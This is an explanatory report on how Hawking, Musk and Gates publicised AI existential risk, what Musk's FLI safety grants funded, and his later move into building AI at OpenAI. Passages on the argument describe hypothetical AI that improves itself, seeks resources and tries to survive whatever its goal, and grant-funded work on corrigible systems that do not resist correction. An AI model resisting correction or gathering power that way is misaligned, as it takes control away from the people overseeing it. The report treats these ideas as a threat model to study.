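# Public figures and AI risk: how famous scientists and wealthy technologists have shaped funding, attention and policy

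## What did Hawking, Musk and Gates warn about, and where did the argument come from?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Before 2014, mostly mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists wrote about it, and few others read their work. Then, within ten months, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates all warned about it publicly. All three were famous, but not for work on AI. People have argued ever since about what the warnings achieved and whether the three men knew enough to give them.

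*AI safety research* aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. *AI alignment* is the part of that research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A *public figure* here is someone widely known for wealth or for achievement outside AI, who is not building AI systems at the time they speak or donate. An *insider* builds AI systems or leads a company that does. Insiders usually know more about the technology and also have a product to sell, so the same statement can deserve different weight depending on who says it. Some public figures become insiders, as Musk later did.

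The field of AI safety was tiny when the three men spoke. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put its total spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. That estimate covers only organisations working explicitly on the danger from superintelligence, and leaves out mainstream computer scientists' work on verifying and controlling software, some of which may turn out to help. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists 70 groups that have done technical safety research. Only four of them, including the AI company DeepMind, date from before 2014. The same analysis counts about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, technical and non-technical together. The technical side grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly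 afterwards, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting its growth to what famous people said in 2014.

### The warnings in order

In the spring of 2014, four scientists opened an article about artificial intelligence by discussing *Transcendence*, a science-fiction film then in cinemas. The Huffington Post carried a version in April, according to Live Science's *Stephen Hawking*. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published it in The Independent on 1 May, under a headline that began *Stephen Hawking* and did not name his three co-authors. These were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written a textbook on AI, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

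The four wrote that success in creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last. They gave no date and did not predict disaster. They mentioned autonomous weapons in the near term and economic upheaval in the medium term, and wrote that "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that the problem was being neglected. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they argued, humanity would presumably not just reply that it would leave the lights on, yet that was "more or less what is happening with AI". They named four small institutes as the only places doing much serious research, and asked readers what they could do to improve the odds.

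Three of the authors had ties to those institutes. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as the University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned when it publicised the article. Tegmark had also just co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The biographical note in The Independent lists their professorships, prizes and books but neither of these ties. Scientists can properly recommend work they believe in, but the article was more an appeal from inside a small network that already included a leading AI researcher than the spontaneous worry of four eminent outsiders, as a newspaper reader would have taken it to be.

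Musk gave a briefer warning on Twitter at the start of August 2014, when he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014) reproduced this tweet and another from the same day in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, though neither tweet mentions robots. In the second, Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed.

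On 24 October, at a conference for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department, an audience member asked Musk whether he had plans to enter the field of AI. In the transcript that accompanies The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, he skips that part of the question and talks about the danger. He said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI, and that he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. He compared AI research to the story of a man with a pentagram and holy water who summons a demon, sure that he can control it. "Doesn't work out," Musk said. The headline of Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) left out his hedges and presented "biggest existential threat" as a flat statement.

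By then Musk had already invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build software that thinks like a person. He had told CNBC in June that he wanted to "keep an eye on" AI because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. He had also joined the same Cambridge advisory board as Hawking several months earlier, according to *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Investing in an AI company did not make Musk a builder of AI, but it brought him closer to being one than Hawking ever was.

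### The BBC answer and its headlines

Hawking's most famous sentence comes from a television interview on several subjects, which the BBC broadcast on 2 December 2014. Intel had built him a new communication system, with software from the British company SwiftKey that learned his habits and suggested his next word, so Hawking used a simple form of AI every day. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* presents his warning as a response to a question about this equipment. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, an AI researcher's reply to Hawking, reports instead that he was asked how far engineers had come towards creating artificial intelligence. The second question better fits the way his answer begins.

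The news agency AFP quoted Hawking at length in a report carried by Space Daily, *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014). Hawking first said that the "primitive forms of artificial intelligence we already have, have proved very useful". He then gave the warning that was widely repeated, that developing "full artificial intelligence" could "spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that such a machine would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete.

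Editors shortened Hawking's warning in much the same way. In the BBC's headline AI could end mankind, in AFP's it could spell the end of the human race, and City AM's *Stephen Hawking* and Live Science used almost identical words. The Register's *Hawking* (2014) went furthest, with "RISE of the MACHINES could DESTROY HUMANITY". All five headlines kept "could" but dropped "full", the word that separated a hypothetical machine equal to a human mind from the predictive text on Hawking's own screen.

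Below the headlines, AFP and The Register quoted Hawking's praise of existing AI, the BBC paraphrased it after several paragraphs, and Live Science left it out. So most readers who went past the headline could have found it. Hawking complained the next year that "media often misrepresent what is actually said". In this case he was about half right, because the headlines broadened what he feared but did not invent the fear. He had also offered no date, probability or remedy that an editor could have kept in. The short version has lasted. When the New York Post ran the warning again on 1 May 2023, five years after Hawking's death, enough readers wondered whether it was genuine that Snopes (2023) checked it and confirmed that it was.

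### Gates, and Hawking's later speeches

Gates was the last of the three to comment, and he said the least. In a Reddit question session on 28 January 2015 (Engadget, *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*, 2015), a user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he wrote. He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be positive if people managed it well. A few decades later, he wrote, the intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

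Gates said little more than that about the danger, and in the same session he talked happily about a Microsoft assistant that would remember everything for its users. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* and The Week's *Bill Gates*, which had him calling AI a threat to humans, both put his view more strongly than he had. Gates did add an order of events, with effects on jobs coming first and danger decades later, but he gave no argument for it.

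The agreement between Hawking, Musk and Gates counts for less as evidence than three separate judgments would, because the men were connected. Hawking had written with Tegmark, both Hawking and Musk became scientific advisers to Tegmark's FLI and signed its open letter of January 2015, and Gates cited Musk. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* oversimplifies when it describes all three as responding to Tegmark's founding of FLI. Musk was answering someone in an audience, Hawking a journalist and Gates a stranger on the internet. Newspapers presented a growing list of great minds who had reached the same conclusion, but it is fairer to say that Hawking and Musk belonged to one circle that shared ideas and some advisory boards, and that Gates found those ideas convincing.

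Hawking kept returning to the subject until shortly before he died in 2018. On 19 October 2016 he spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre in Cambridge. He said powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which. University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, a transcript of the speech, repeats whole phrases from the Independent article that Hawking had published jointly with an AI professor, but replaces a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with a later computer's victory at the board game Go.

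In April 2017 Hawking told a technology conference in Beijing by video that AI would be either the best thing or the worst, according to a transcript published by the Chinese science blog zhishifenzi (2017). China Daily (2017) instead reported his 2014 remark about the end of the human race. At the Web Summit in Lisbon that November, he said "I am an optimist" but also that, without preparation, AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation. The National used the warning in its headline, *AI could be 'worst event in the history of our civilisation'*, while Detrick (2017) emphasised his uncertainty in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All*. Detrick also noted that Hawking had told Wired a week earlier that AI would eventually replace humans entirely.

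In his Lisbon speech, Hawking said people could not know whether AI would infinitely help them, ignore and sideline them, or conceivably destroy them. Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, had used nearly the same words three years earlier in the BBC's report on its interview with Hawking, which presented Carpenter as the optimist. It is unclear how the sentence got from Carpenter to Hawking, but the similarity suggests that their views were closer than the BBC's report had made them look.

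### The argument step by step

The argument behind the slogans rests on a premise about physics and minds. Hawking and his co-authors pointed out in 2014 that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. By 2016 he was saying that he saw "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve. Anyone who rejects this premise, as *Fear artificial stupidity* does, need not accept the rest of the argument.

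The next step is usually credited to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this rapid series of improvements an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

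Self-improvement leads to an explosion only if the improvements keep coming quickly. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the entire series fits inside two years, however many rounds it has. If each redesign instead takes twice as long as the last, because the easy gains went first, five rounds take 31 years and people have plenty of time to react. In his well-known passage, Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no reason to expect the first pattern over the second.

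Hawking varied in how confidently he predicted that AI would rapidly improve itself. In the spring of 2014, he and his co-authors wrote that machines "could repeatedly improve their design" and that an explosive transition was "possible". Seven months later he told the BBC, this time without co-authors, that a full AI "would take off", which is the least hedged version and the one that most people heard. In October 2015 he was more cautious again, writing in answers to Reddit users that once AI became better than humans at designing AI, "we may face an intelligence explosion" (reprinted in Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*).

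Hawking then claimed that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, cannot keep pace. The contrast with evolution is vivid and appears in neither the Independent article nor Good's passage, but it is probably the weakest step in the argument as he stated it. Humans have long used tools and institutions, rather than evolution, to keep up with change, and in this case they could also use earlier AI systems. His claim depends on AI improving as fast as the previous step assumes, and if it does, the remark about evolution adds little.

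The argument becomes a warning only with its final step, that the machines' aims may conflict with human ones. Without that step, a vastly superior intelligence might serve people very well. Bostrom was the main source for this step. In a passage that Pasick quotes, he wrote that people cannot assume a superintelligence would share values such as benevolence or humility. It would be no less possible, "and probably technically easier", to build one whose only final value is calculating the decimals of pi. Such a machine would have no malice toward people, but they would be in the way as it acquired computers and the energy and matter to build them.

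Hawking left this step out at the BBC, and critics seized on the omission. Charlie Ortiz, an AI researcher at the software company Nuance, told Live Science he saw no reason why smarter machines would want to destroy anyone. Hawking supplied the missing step ten months later on Reddit. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He gave the example of someone building a hydroelectric dam, who floods the ants in the valley without hating them. He also credited the researcher Steve Omohundro with the point that an extremely intelligent machine will probably try to survive and gather resources whatever its goal, because both help with almost any goal. This is by far the best statement of the case that any of the three men gave, but it is much less famous than the BBC sentence.

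Musk's demon metaphor captures the idea of a summoner who wrongly trusts his means of control. But it also implies that AI would be malicious, and the book Musk had recommended in August explains at length why the danger doesn't depend on malice. Hawking made a similar mistake in 2016, when he said that AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicted with ours. The pi-calculating machine needs no will of its own, because it does exactly what its designers built it to do.

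### What Good wrote, and what later writers left out

Good's argument had earlier versions, including one of his own. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the idea of machines that learn, improve and take over to a 1951 talk by Turing. An essay by Good (1962) has a simpler version of his later argument. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, he reasoned, then for much more money they could probably build one with that of a baby, and for slightly more still, one with that of the baby Newton. They could then teach this machine how it was made and ask it to design something larger and cheaper.

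Hawking and his co-authors cited Good directly, writing of what "Irving Good realised in 1965". "Realised" overstates Good's claim, since his paper has "Speculations" in its title. Musk got the argument through Bostrom, who credits Good with perhaps the first statement of the scenario, in a passage of *Superintelligence* that the e-book service Bookmate reproduces.

Both branches of the argument lost much of Good's own attitude. Barrat noticed two omissions in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI risk. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good also wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later writers often cut. That condition contains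 the whole problem of alignment, which Good apparently expected the machine itself to solve. Barrat also learned from Good's longtime assistant that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

Good also predicted that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. *Technological Singularity* quotes this prediction; its author, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, made the word "singularity" popular for this kind of runaway change. Nobody built the machine in that time, but this does not refute Good's reasoning, which doesn't depend on a date. The missed date may help explain why Hawking, on Reddit, told people not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetimes. His advice fits poorly with Gates's "few decades".

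### How a warning could change anything

Public figures can affect the outcome through money, attention and access to policymakers. The $10 million Musk pledged to FLI in January 2015 was more than five times what the whole field had spent the year before. Hawking's warnings reached people who would never read a book by Bostrom, and some of them may have changed their opinions or careers as a result. Policymakers will meet Gates or Musk sooner than they will meet an unknown researcher with the same message.

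It is easy to show that a public figure donated money or made a statement, but measuring the result requires an estimate of the *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the donation or statement. At the opening in Cambridge, Hawking told the audience that in 2014 "I and a few others called for more research", and that he was very glad someone had been listening. His call may have influenced the funders. But Cambridge had had a centre for existential risk since 2012, and investment in AI was climbing steeply, so the university might well have found money for a second centre without him. To credit him with it, one would need to know what the funders were already planning in the spring of 2014 and what changed their minds.

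The same difficulty affects the field as a whole. Its spending roughly doubled in 2015, to $3.3 million, and AI Impacts attributed most of the rise to growth at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and to industry researchers starting to take part. The warnings could explain the timing, but Bostrom's book could explain it equally well, and so could the technical progress that was giving companies their own reasons to pay attention.

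## What did Musk's $10 million for AI safety research pay for?

Musk's pledge paid for most of a round of 37 grants in 2015 and all of a second round of ten in 2018. The grants were small, and many would not have covered the cost of one graduate student. Even so, the first round accounted for over a third of the field's spending in 2016. Some of the work would have gone ahead without Musk. The only published evaluation comes from an organisation that helped pay for the programme.

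### From Puerto Rico to 300 applications

Musk's gift followed a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, where AI researchers and others discussed the future of AI, according to FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). The conference had 79 participants, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and FLI, covered the whole cost, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Musk took part. On 15 January, CSER (2015) announced his $10 million gift, most of it for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics.

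Musk presented the gift as a response to FLI's open letter on AI research, which several leaders of corporate AI laboratories had signed. Kumar reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015) that Musk said leading researchers were calling AI safety important and that he agreed with them. He had been warning about AI since August, so the letter probably didn't persuade him, but it gave him respected allies and an organisation that was ready to spend the money.

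FLI moved quickly, publishing a call for proposals on 22 January and setting a first deadline of 1 March, according to its *Grants Timeline* (Future of Life Institute, 2015). In the call, FLI offered about $6 million for projects of up to three years and promised confidential peer review like that of the big American science agencies (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. A panel made the final choice in late June, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants.

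FLI could spend only $6 million of Musk's money in this round, and only $2 million of that in each of three years. A one-year project could draw only on the first year's money, so FLI could have spent the full sum only if every project had lasted three years. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, eased both limits by adding $1,186,000. It was then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains the decision. Open Philanthropy's staff had read the first-round applications and concluded that FLI would have to reject promising ones. They also wanted the first competition of this kind to go well, because talented academics might lose interest in AI safety if FLI turned them away.

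According to the same document, the judging favoured cheaper projects. On the advice of first-round reviewers, FLI told finalists by email that it expected a much higher success rate for projects costing $250,000 than for those costing $500,000, and a higher rate still at $100,000. Some strong proposals from leading institutions then dropped out. GiveWell suspected that the pressure on budgets had contributed, and that it might partly explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems. Only two of the 32 research projects had summaries that focused on deep learning. Fuxin Li received $121,642 to study how to tell when an image-recognition network is about to be wrong, and Kaj Sotala received $20,000 to study whether machines could learn moral concepts.

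The field was so small that the people awarding the grants often knew the applicants. Daniel Dewey, who did much of the work of running the competition, was a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Bostrom received the largest grant. The largest research project went to Stuart Russell, whom FLI's annual report calls "FLI's Stuart Russell". GiveWell's staff attended the final meeting and thought that the panel had judged on quality and had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety community. But the staff disclosed at length that they too had friends and former colleagues among the applicants, so their approval counts for less than an outsider's would.

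### Where the money went

FLI has published different totals for the 2015 round. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, while its current web page, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The individual amounts listed in the annual report add up to $6.70 million:

| Type of grant | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4.76 million |
| Oxford–Cambridge research centre | 1 | $1.50 million |
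| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million |

The average research project received about $149,000, usually spread over two or three years. Roughly $4 million, or 60% of the total, went to technical work, which fits what CSER had announced. The exact share depends on how one classifies a few projects. About $200,000 went to training in clear thinking, including a summer programme for gifted high-school students.

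Bostrom's centre was to work out policies that governments and companies could adopt before anyone built a superintelligence. In his proposal, included in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he argued that policies on nuclear fission and other powerful technologies had often come after the technologies, and that AI safety strategies might take decades to put in place. In early 2017, AI Impacts described the new centre and its host, the Future of Humanity Institute, as the only large-scale centre for AI strategy.

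### What the researchers studied

Several grants funded research on how a machine could work out what people want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, and the system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what someone does and infers what reward that person is pursuing. Russell's team at Berkeley ($342,727) proposed a cooperative version, in which a person and a machine play the same game with different moves available, and the machine has to learn the person's aims in order to serve them. In his summary, Russell gives the example of a machine that could see that people have not cured cancer and wrongly conclude that they don't care about it.

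Owain Evans at Oxford ($227,212) worked on the same difficulty. After observing a choice, a system can update its estimate of someone's preferences with Bayes' rule:

P(preference | choice) ∝ P(choice | preference) × P(preference)

The middle term is a model of how people act on their preferences, and the standard methods assumed that people act on them perfectly. Suppose a system starts with even odds that a woman wants to exercise before work or would rather sleep, and then observes her turning off her alarm. If it assumes perfect choices, the probability that she wants to exercise drops to zero and stays there whatever she does later. If it instead assumes that people who want to exercise turn off the alarm 40% of the time, and people who would rather sleep do so 95% of the time, the probability falls only to about 30%. Evans proposed to build procrastination and impulsiveness into such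 models and compare the results with what people said they preferred. The comparison matters because behaviour alone often cannot show whether someone lacks willpower or wants something else.

Paul Christiano, who received $50,000, wanted a system to do what its human operator would have done if involved. This could be nearly as safe as constant supervision and much cheaper. He named two obstacles. The system might predict the operator wrongly, and some decisions would be too complicated for an unaided operator to judge.

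Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University ($200,000) studied what he called "unknown unknowns", situations that a system's designers never anticipated. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs will usually label a horse as one or the other, often with great confidence. Dietterich planned to add a measure of how much each new case differs from the training examples, so that the system could act cautiously or ask a person for help. The system would first rule out unsafe actions, then choose the most useful one left.

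Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 for research on robots that could explain their actions. Her team worked with mobile service robots that recorded what they sensed and did. The team planned to search these records for the reasons behind an action, so that a person could question the robot and correct it. This approach suits a robot whose engineers designed its behaviour in recognisable parts, but it is much harder to apply to a large neural network, which keeps no readable record of why it did something.

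Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study autonomous weapons. Governments were already insisting on "meaningful human control" over these weapons without agreeing on what the phrase meant. Roff set out to define it, to compile a public dataset of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons, and to get the findings to diplomats through an organisation called Article 36. Michael Webb received $76,318 to study how to tax an increasingly automated economy. Both projects had little to do with superintelligence, and people who knew only Musk's warnings might not have expected his money to pay for them.

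FLI funded both sides of a dispute over whether to rely on mathematical proofs to keep self-modifying AI systems safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $250,000 for mathematical models of AI systems, including "corrigible" ones, which have no incentive to resist programmers who try to correct their goals. Ramana Kumar in Cambridge received $36,750 for a related problem. A system that can rewrite itself might require a proof that the new version will act safely. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no sufficiently strong, consistent proof system can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent one can prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe. Kumar planned to program some partial solutions. Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, received $196,650 to develop an approach without such proofs, which in his view rested on unrealistic assumptions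 and ended up "not proving much at all". He preferred to let a system change in small, reversible steps and test each one against experience.

This variety was deliberate. GiveWell thought it was too early to know which approaches would matter, and was glad to see so many. But with a few million dollars spread so widely, almost nobody received enough to build a research group.

### A narrower second round

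FLI had said in 2015 that it would spend the remaining money on whatever areas looked most promising. In July 2018 it chose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human rather than skill at one task. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten grants totalling almost exactly $2 million. By then Musk had also given money to OpenAI, an AI laboratory he co-founded.

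The two largest grants, $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe's Governance of AI Programme and to Marcus Hutter's mathematical study of how to control a universal AI. Another $224,747 went to The Anh Han of Teesside University to model when competitors in an AI race would keep to a safety agreement. None of the ten projects was about weapons or taxes.

Two people won money in both rounds. Stefano Ermon of Stanford worked on probability estimates with guaranteed accuracy in 2015 and then on inferring the goals of several agents at once. Evans moved from learning preferences to "factored cognition", which means breaking a hard question into pieces small enough for people to handle. His new project addressed the second obstacle Christiano had named three years earlier, which was how a person can oversee decisions too complicated to judge unaided.

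The two rounds account for about $8 million of Musk's $10 million, and the grant announcements do not explain the rest.

### What came of the grants

By April 2017, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the first round and 87 workshops that the funded researchers had organised or taken part in. In July 2018, FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna put the number at "over 40 papers", probably repeating the earlier count, so the final total may be higher. These counts don't measure the papers' quality or how many of them the same researchers would have written anyway.

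Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is the only evaluation, and it is not independent. Open Philanthropy had helped fund the grants and had since hired Dewey, and FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication. The update also appeared about halfway through the three-year projects and does not name most of the projects it assesses. Nobody without a stake in the programme appears to have published an assessment of either round.

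In Open Philanthropy's review of its own grant, Dewey thought that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. Eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many people in the movement were already worried about AI, so these recipients would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. The staff had little confidence in these judgments because they had not studied the projects in depth. They had also become more worried that researchers were describing their existing work as AI safety to win grants. That would not be surprising, since there were 300 applicants and they had only about six weeks to write a first proposal.

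Russell's programme is the one that most clearly outlasted its grant. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with a grant from Open Philanthropy, whose list of possible research topics begins with inverse reinforcement learning. Two of his collaborators there, Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, had also received FLI grants. But Russell was already writing about the danger from AI in 2014, and a prominent professor with a research idea could probably have found his $342,727 elsewhere.

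AI Impacts received one of the smaller grants, $49,310, and used it to keep a part-time researcher for another year. It later published the estimates of the field's spending used in this report, which a guest author compiled.

What happened to the ideas is harder to trace. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history posted on the forum LessWrong, shows a burst of new technical directions between 2015 and 2017. It records few notable events in value learning after about 2021, although researchers still publish on the subject. The burst coincided with FLI's grants, but companies were also starting their own safety teams in those years.

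### How much would have happened without the gift?

Musk's gift can explain very little of the rise in the field's spending from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.3 million in 2015. Universities are slow to spend new grants, and AI Impacts assumed that FLI's researchers spent none of their money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. On that schedule, $1.9 million of the $5.2 million that went to everything except the Oxford–Cambridge centre was spent in 2016. A third of the centre's budget adds another $0.5 million. The programme therefore accounted for about $2.4 million of the $6.6 million that the field spent that year, and for most of the growth since 2015. After subtracting Open Philanthropy's contribution, Musk's share was about $2 million, or 30% of the field's spending.

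The counterfactual effect is smaller than that, because some of the researchers would have found other money. GiveWell thought it fairly likely that some projects would have done so, but doubted that most would. Musk raised the field's spending in 2016 by about 44% if none of his $2 million replaced money from elsewhere, and by about 18% if half of it did. The true figure is probably between the two, which is a large effect for one donor but much smaller than comparing $10 million with the field's 2014 budget suggests.

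The estimate for useful research is lower still. Open Philanthropy considered nine projects both promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise. At the average grant size, excluding the centre, those nine would have cost about $1.3 million. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding cut-off until Open Philanthropy added its $1.2 million. Judging by their first-year reports, six of those eight went fairly well and two made less progress than expected.

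The gift could also have mattered through its effect on other donors. It at first made Open Philanthropy, which became a major funder of the field, more hesitant, because its staff could not tell what gaps would be left for them to fill. Open Philanthropy was already investigating AI risk in 2014, and paused only when it learned of the Puerto Rico conference. In March 2015 it called the conference "a major update", mainly because the open letter showed that people with relevant expertise took the risk seriously. Tallinn had paid for the conference, which took place before Musk announced his gift.

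But FLI's competition did change Open Philanthropy's plans. In March, its staff thought the field was too small to need a full-time specialist, and their first priority was to hire someone for biosecurity. They then spent so much time on the FLI grant that the biosecurity search suffered, as GiveWell admitted that September in its *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015). By then they saw the number of projects growing and thought AI might need a specialist after all. The next year, Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority and had Dewey working on it full-time.

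Open Philanthropy would probably have funded AI safety without Musk, since it had the money, knew the arguments and had found the experts' letter convincing. It might have started about a year later and with different staff. In a field this small, that delay could have mattered more than any of the 37 grants, but there is no good way to measure the effect.

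## How did Musk go from funding safety research to building AI?

In December 2015, eleven months after he pledged $10 million for safety research, Musk helped found OpenAI, a laboratory that set out to build the technology he had been warning about. Since then he has mostly spoken about the danger as an insider. He left OpenAI in 2018 after a dispute over who would control it, started a competitor called xAI in 2023, and lost a lawsuit against his former partners in 2026. His stated reason for building AI stayed much the same throughout: somebody was going to build dangerously powerful AI, and he did not trust whoever was ahead.

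### A laboratory to compete with Google

In 2015 Google was ahead in AI. It had bought DeepMind the year before, although Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, had tried to prevent the sale. Musk's distrust of Google came partly from arguments with his friend Larry Page, the company's co-founder, about whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Tegmark heard one of these arguments at a party and described it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Page thought digital life was a natural and desirable next step in evolution, and he called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans.

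In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which became public years later through Musk's lawsuit, contains most of the reasoning behind OpenAI. That includes the premise that nobody can stop AI, which neither man defended at any length.

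OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, describing itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Its researchers would publish their work and share any patents. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best protection against misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it, so that no small group held overwhelming power.

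This plan would spread power among more builders, which helps if the main danger is that one company will own superintelligence and abuse it. But if the main danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence, as Bostrom argued in the book Musk had recommended, each extra builder adds another chance of failure and gives everyone else another reason to hurry. The blogger Scott Alexander made this objection within days, in an essay called *Should AI Be Open?*. The founders were also less committed to openness than they sounded. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and the others that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building powerful AI, and Musk agreed.

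OpenAI's launch announcement said its backers had committed $1 billion. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had planned to raise $100 million, according to emails that OpenAI published in 2024. Musk told them to announce the larger sum because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not provide. He eventually gave about 4% of the billion: $38 million, according to the Associated Press report in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or about $44 million, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The announcement had warned that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years. Musk's share was still large, because OpenAI says that all its other donors together gave a little over $90 million. He put roughly four times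 as much into building AI as he had pledged for safety research.

### The quarrel of 2017

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need far more computing power than donations could buy, and began to discuss a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. In September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that these terms would give him a path to absolute control over AGI. They reminded him that he had helped to start OpenAI because he feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship, and said it made no sense to build a structure that could let Musk become a dictator instead. Musk replied the same day that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit.

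Both sides later quoted from this exchange. Musk could cite his demand that OpenAI stay a nonprofit, while OpenAI could reply that he made it only after failing to get control of a for-profit. Early in 2018 he suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would have funded it. The others refused, and he left the board that February. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work, which was true but omitted the dispute over control.

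Musk was also warning politicians that year. In a July speech to American state governors, he called for swift government intervention and said, "I have access to the very most cutting edge AI" (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*). He did have this access, because he co-chaired a laboratory that was competing to build the technology. Within about two months, he was trying to take charge of that laboratory.

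### The trial in Oakland

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. The trial opened in a federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk asked the court to remove Altman, undo OpenAI's conversion into a company and order the return of up to $134 billion, or $150 billion in some reports. The money would go to OpenAI's charitable arm, not to Musk. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would not let the trial become a debate about the dangers of AI, so the two sides argued about promises, money and character.

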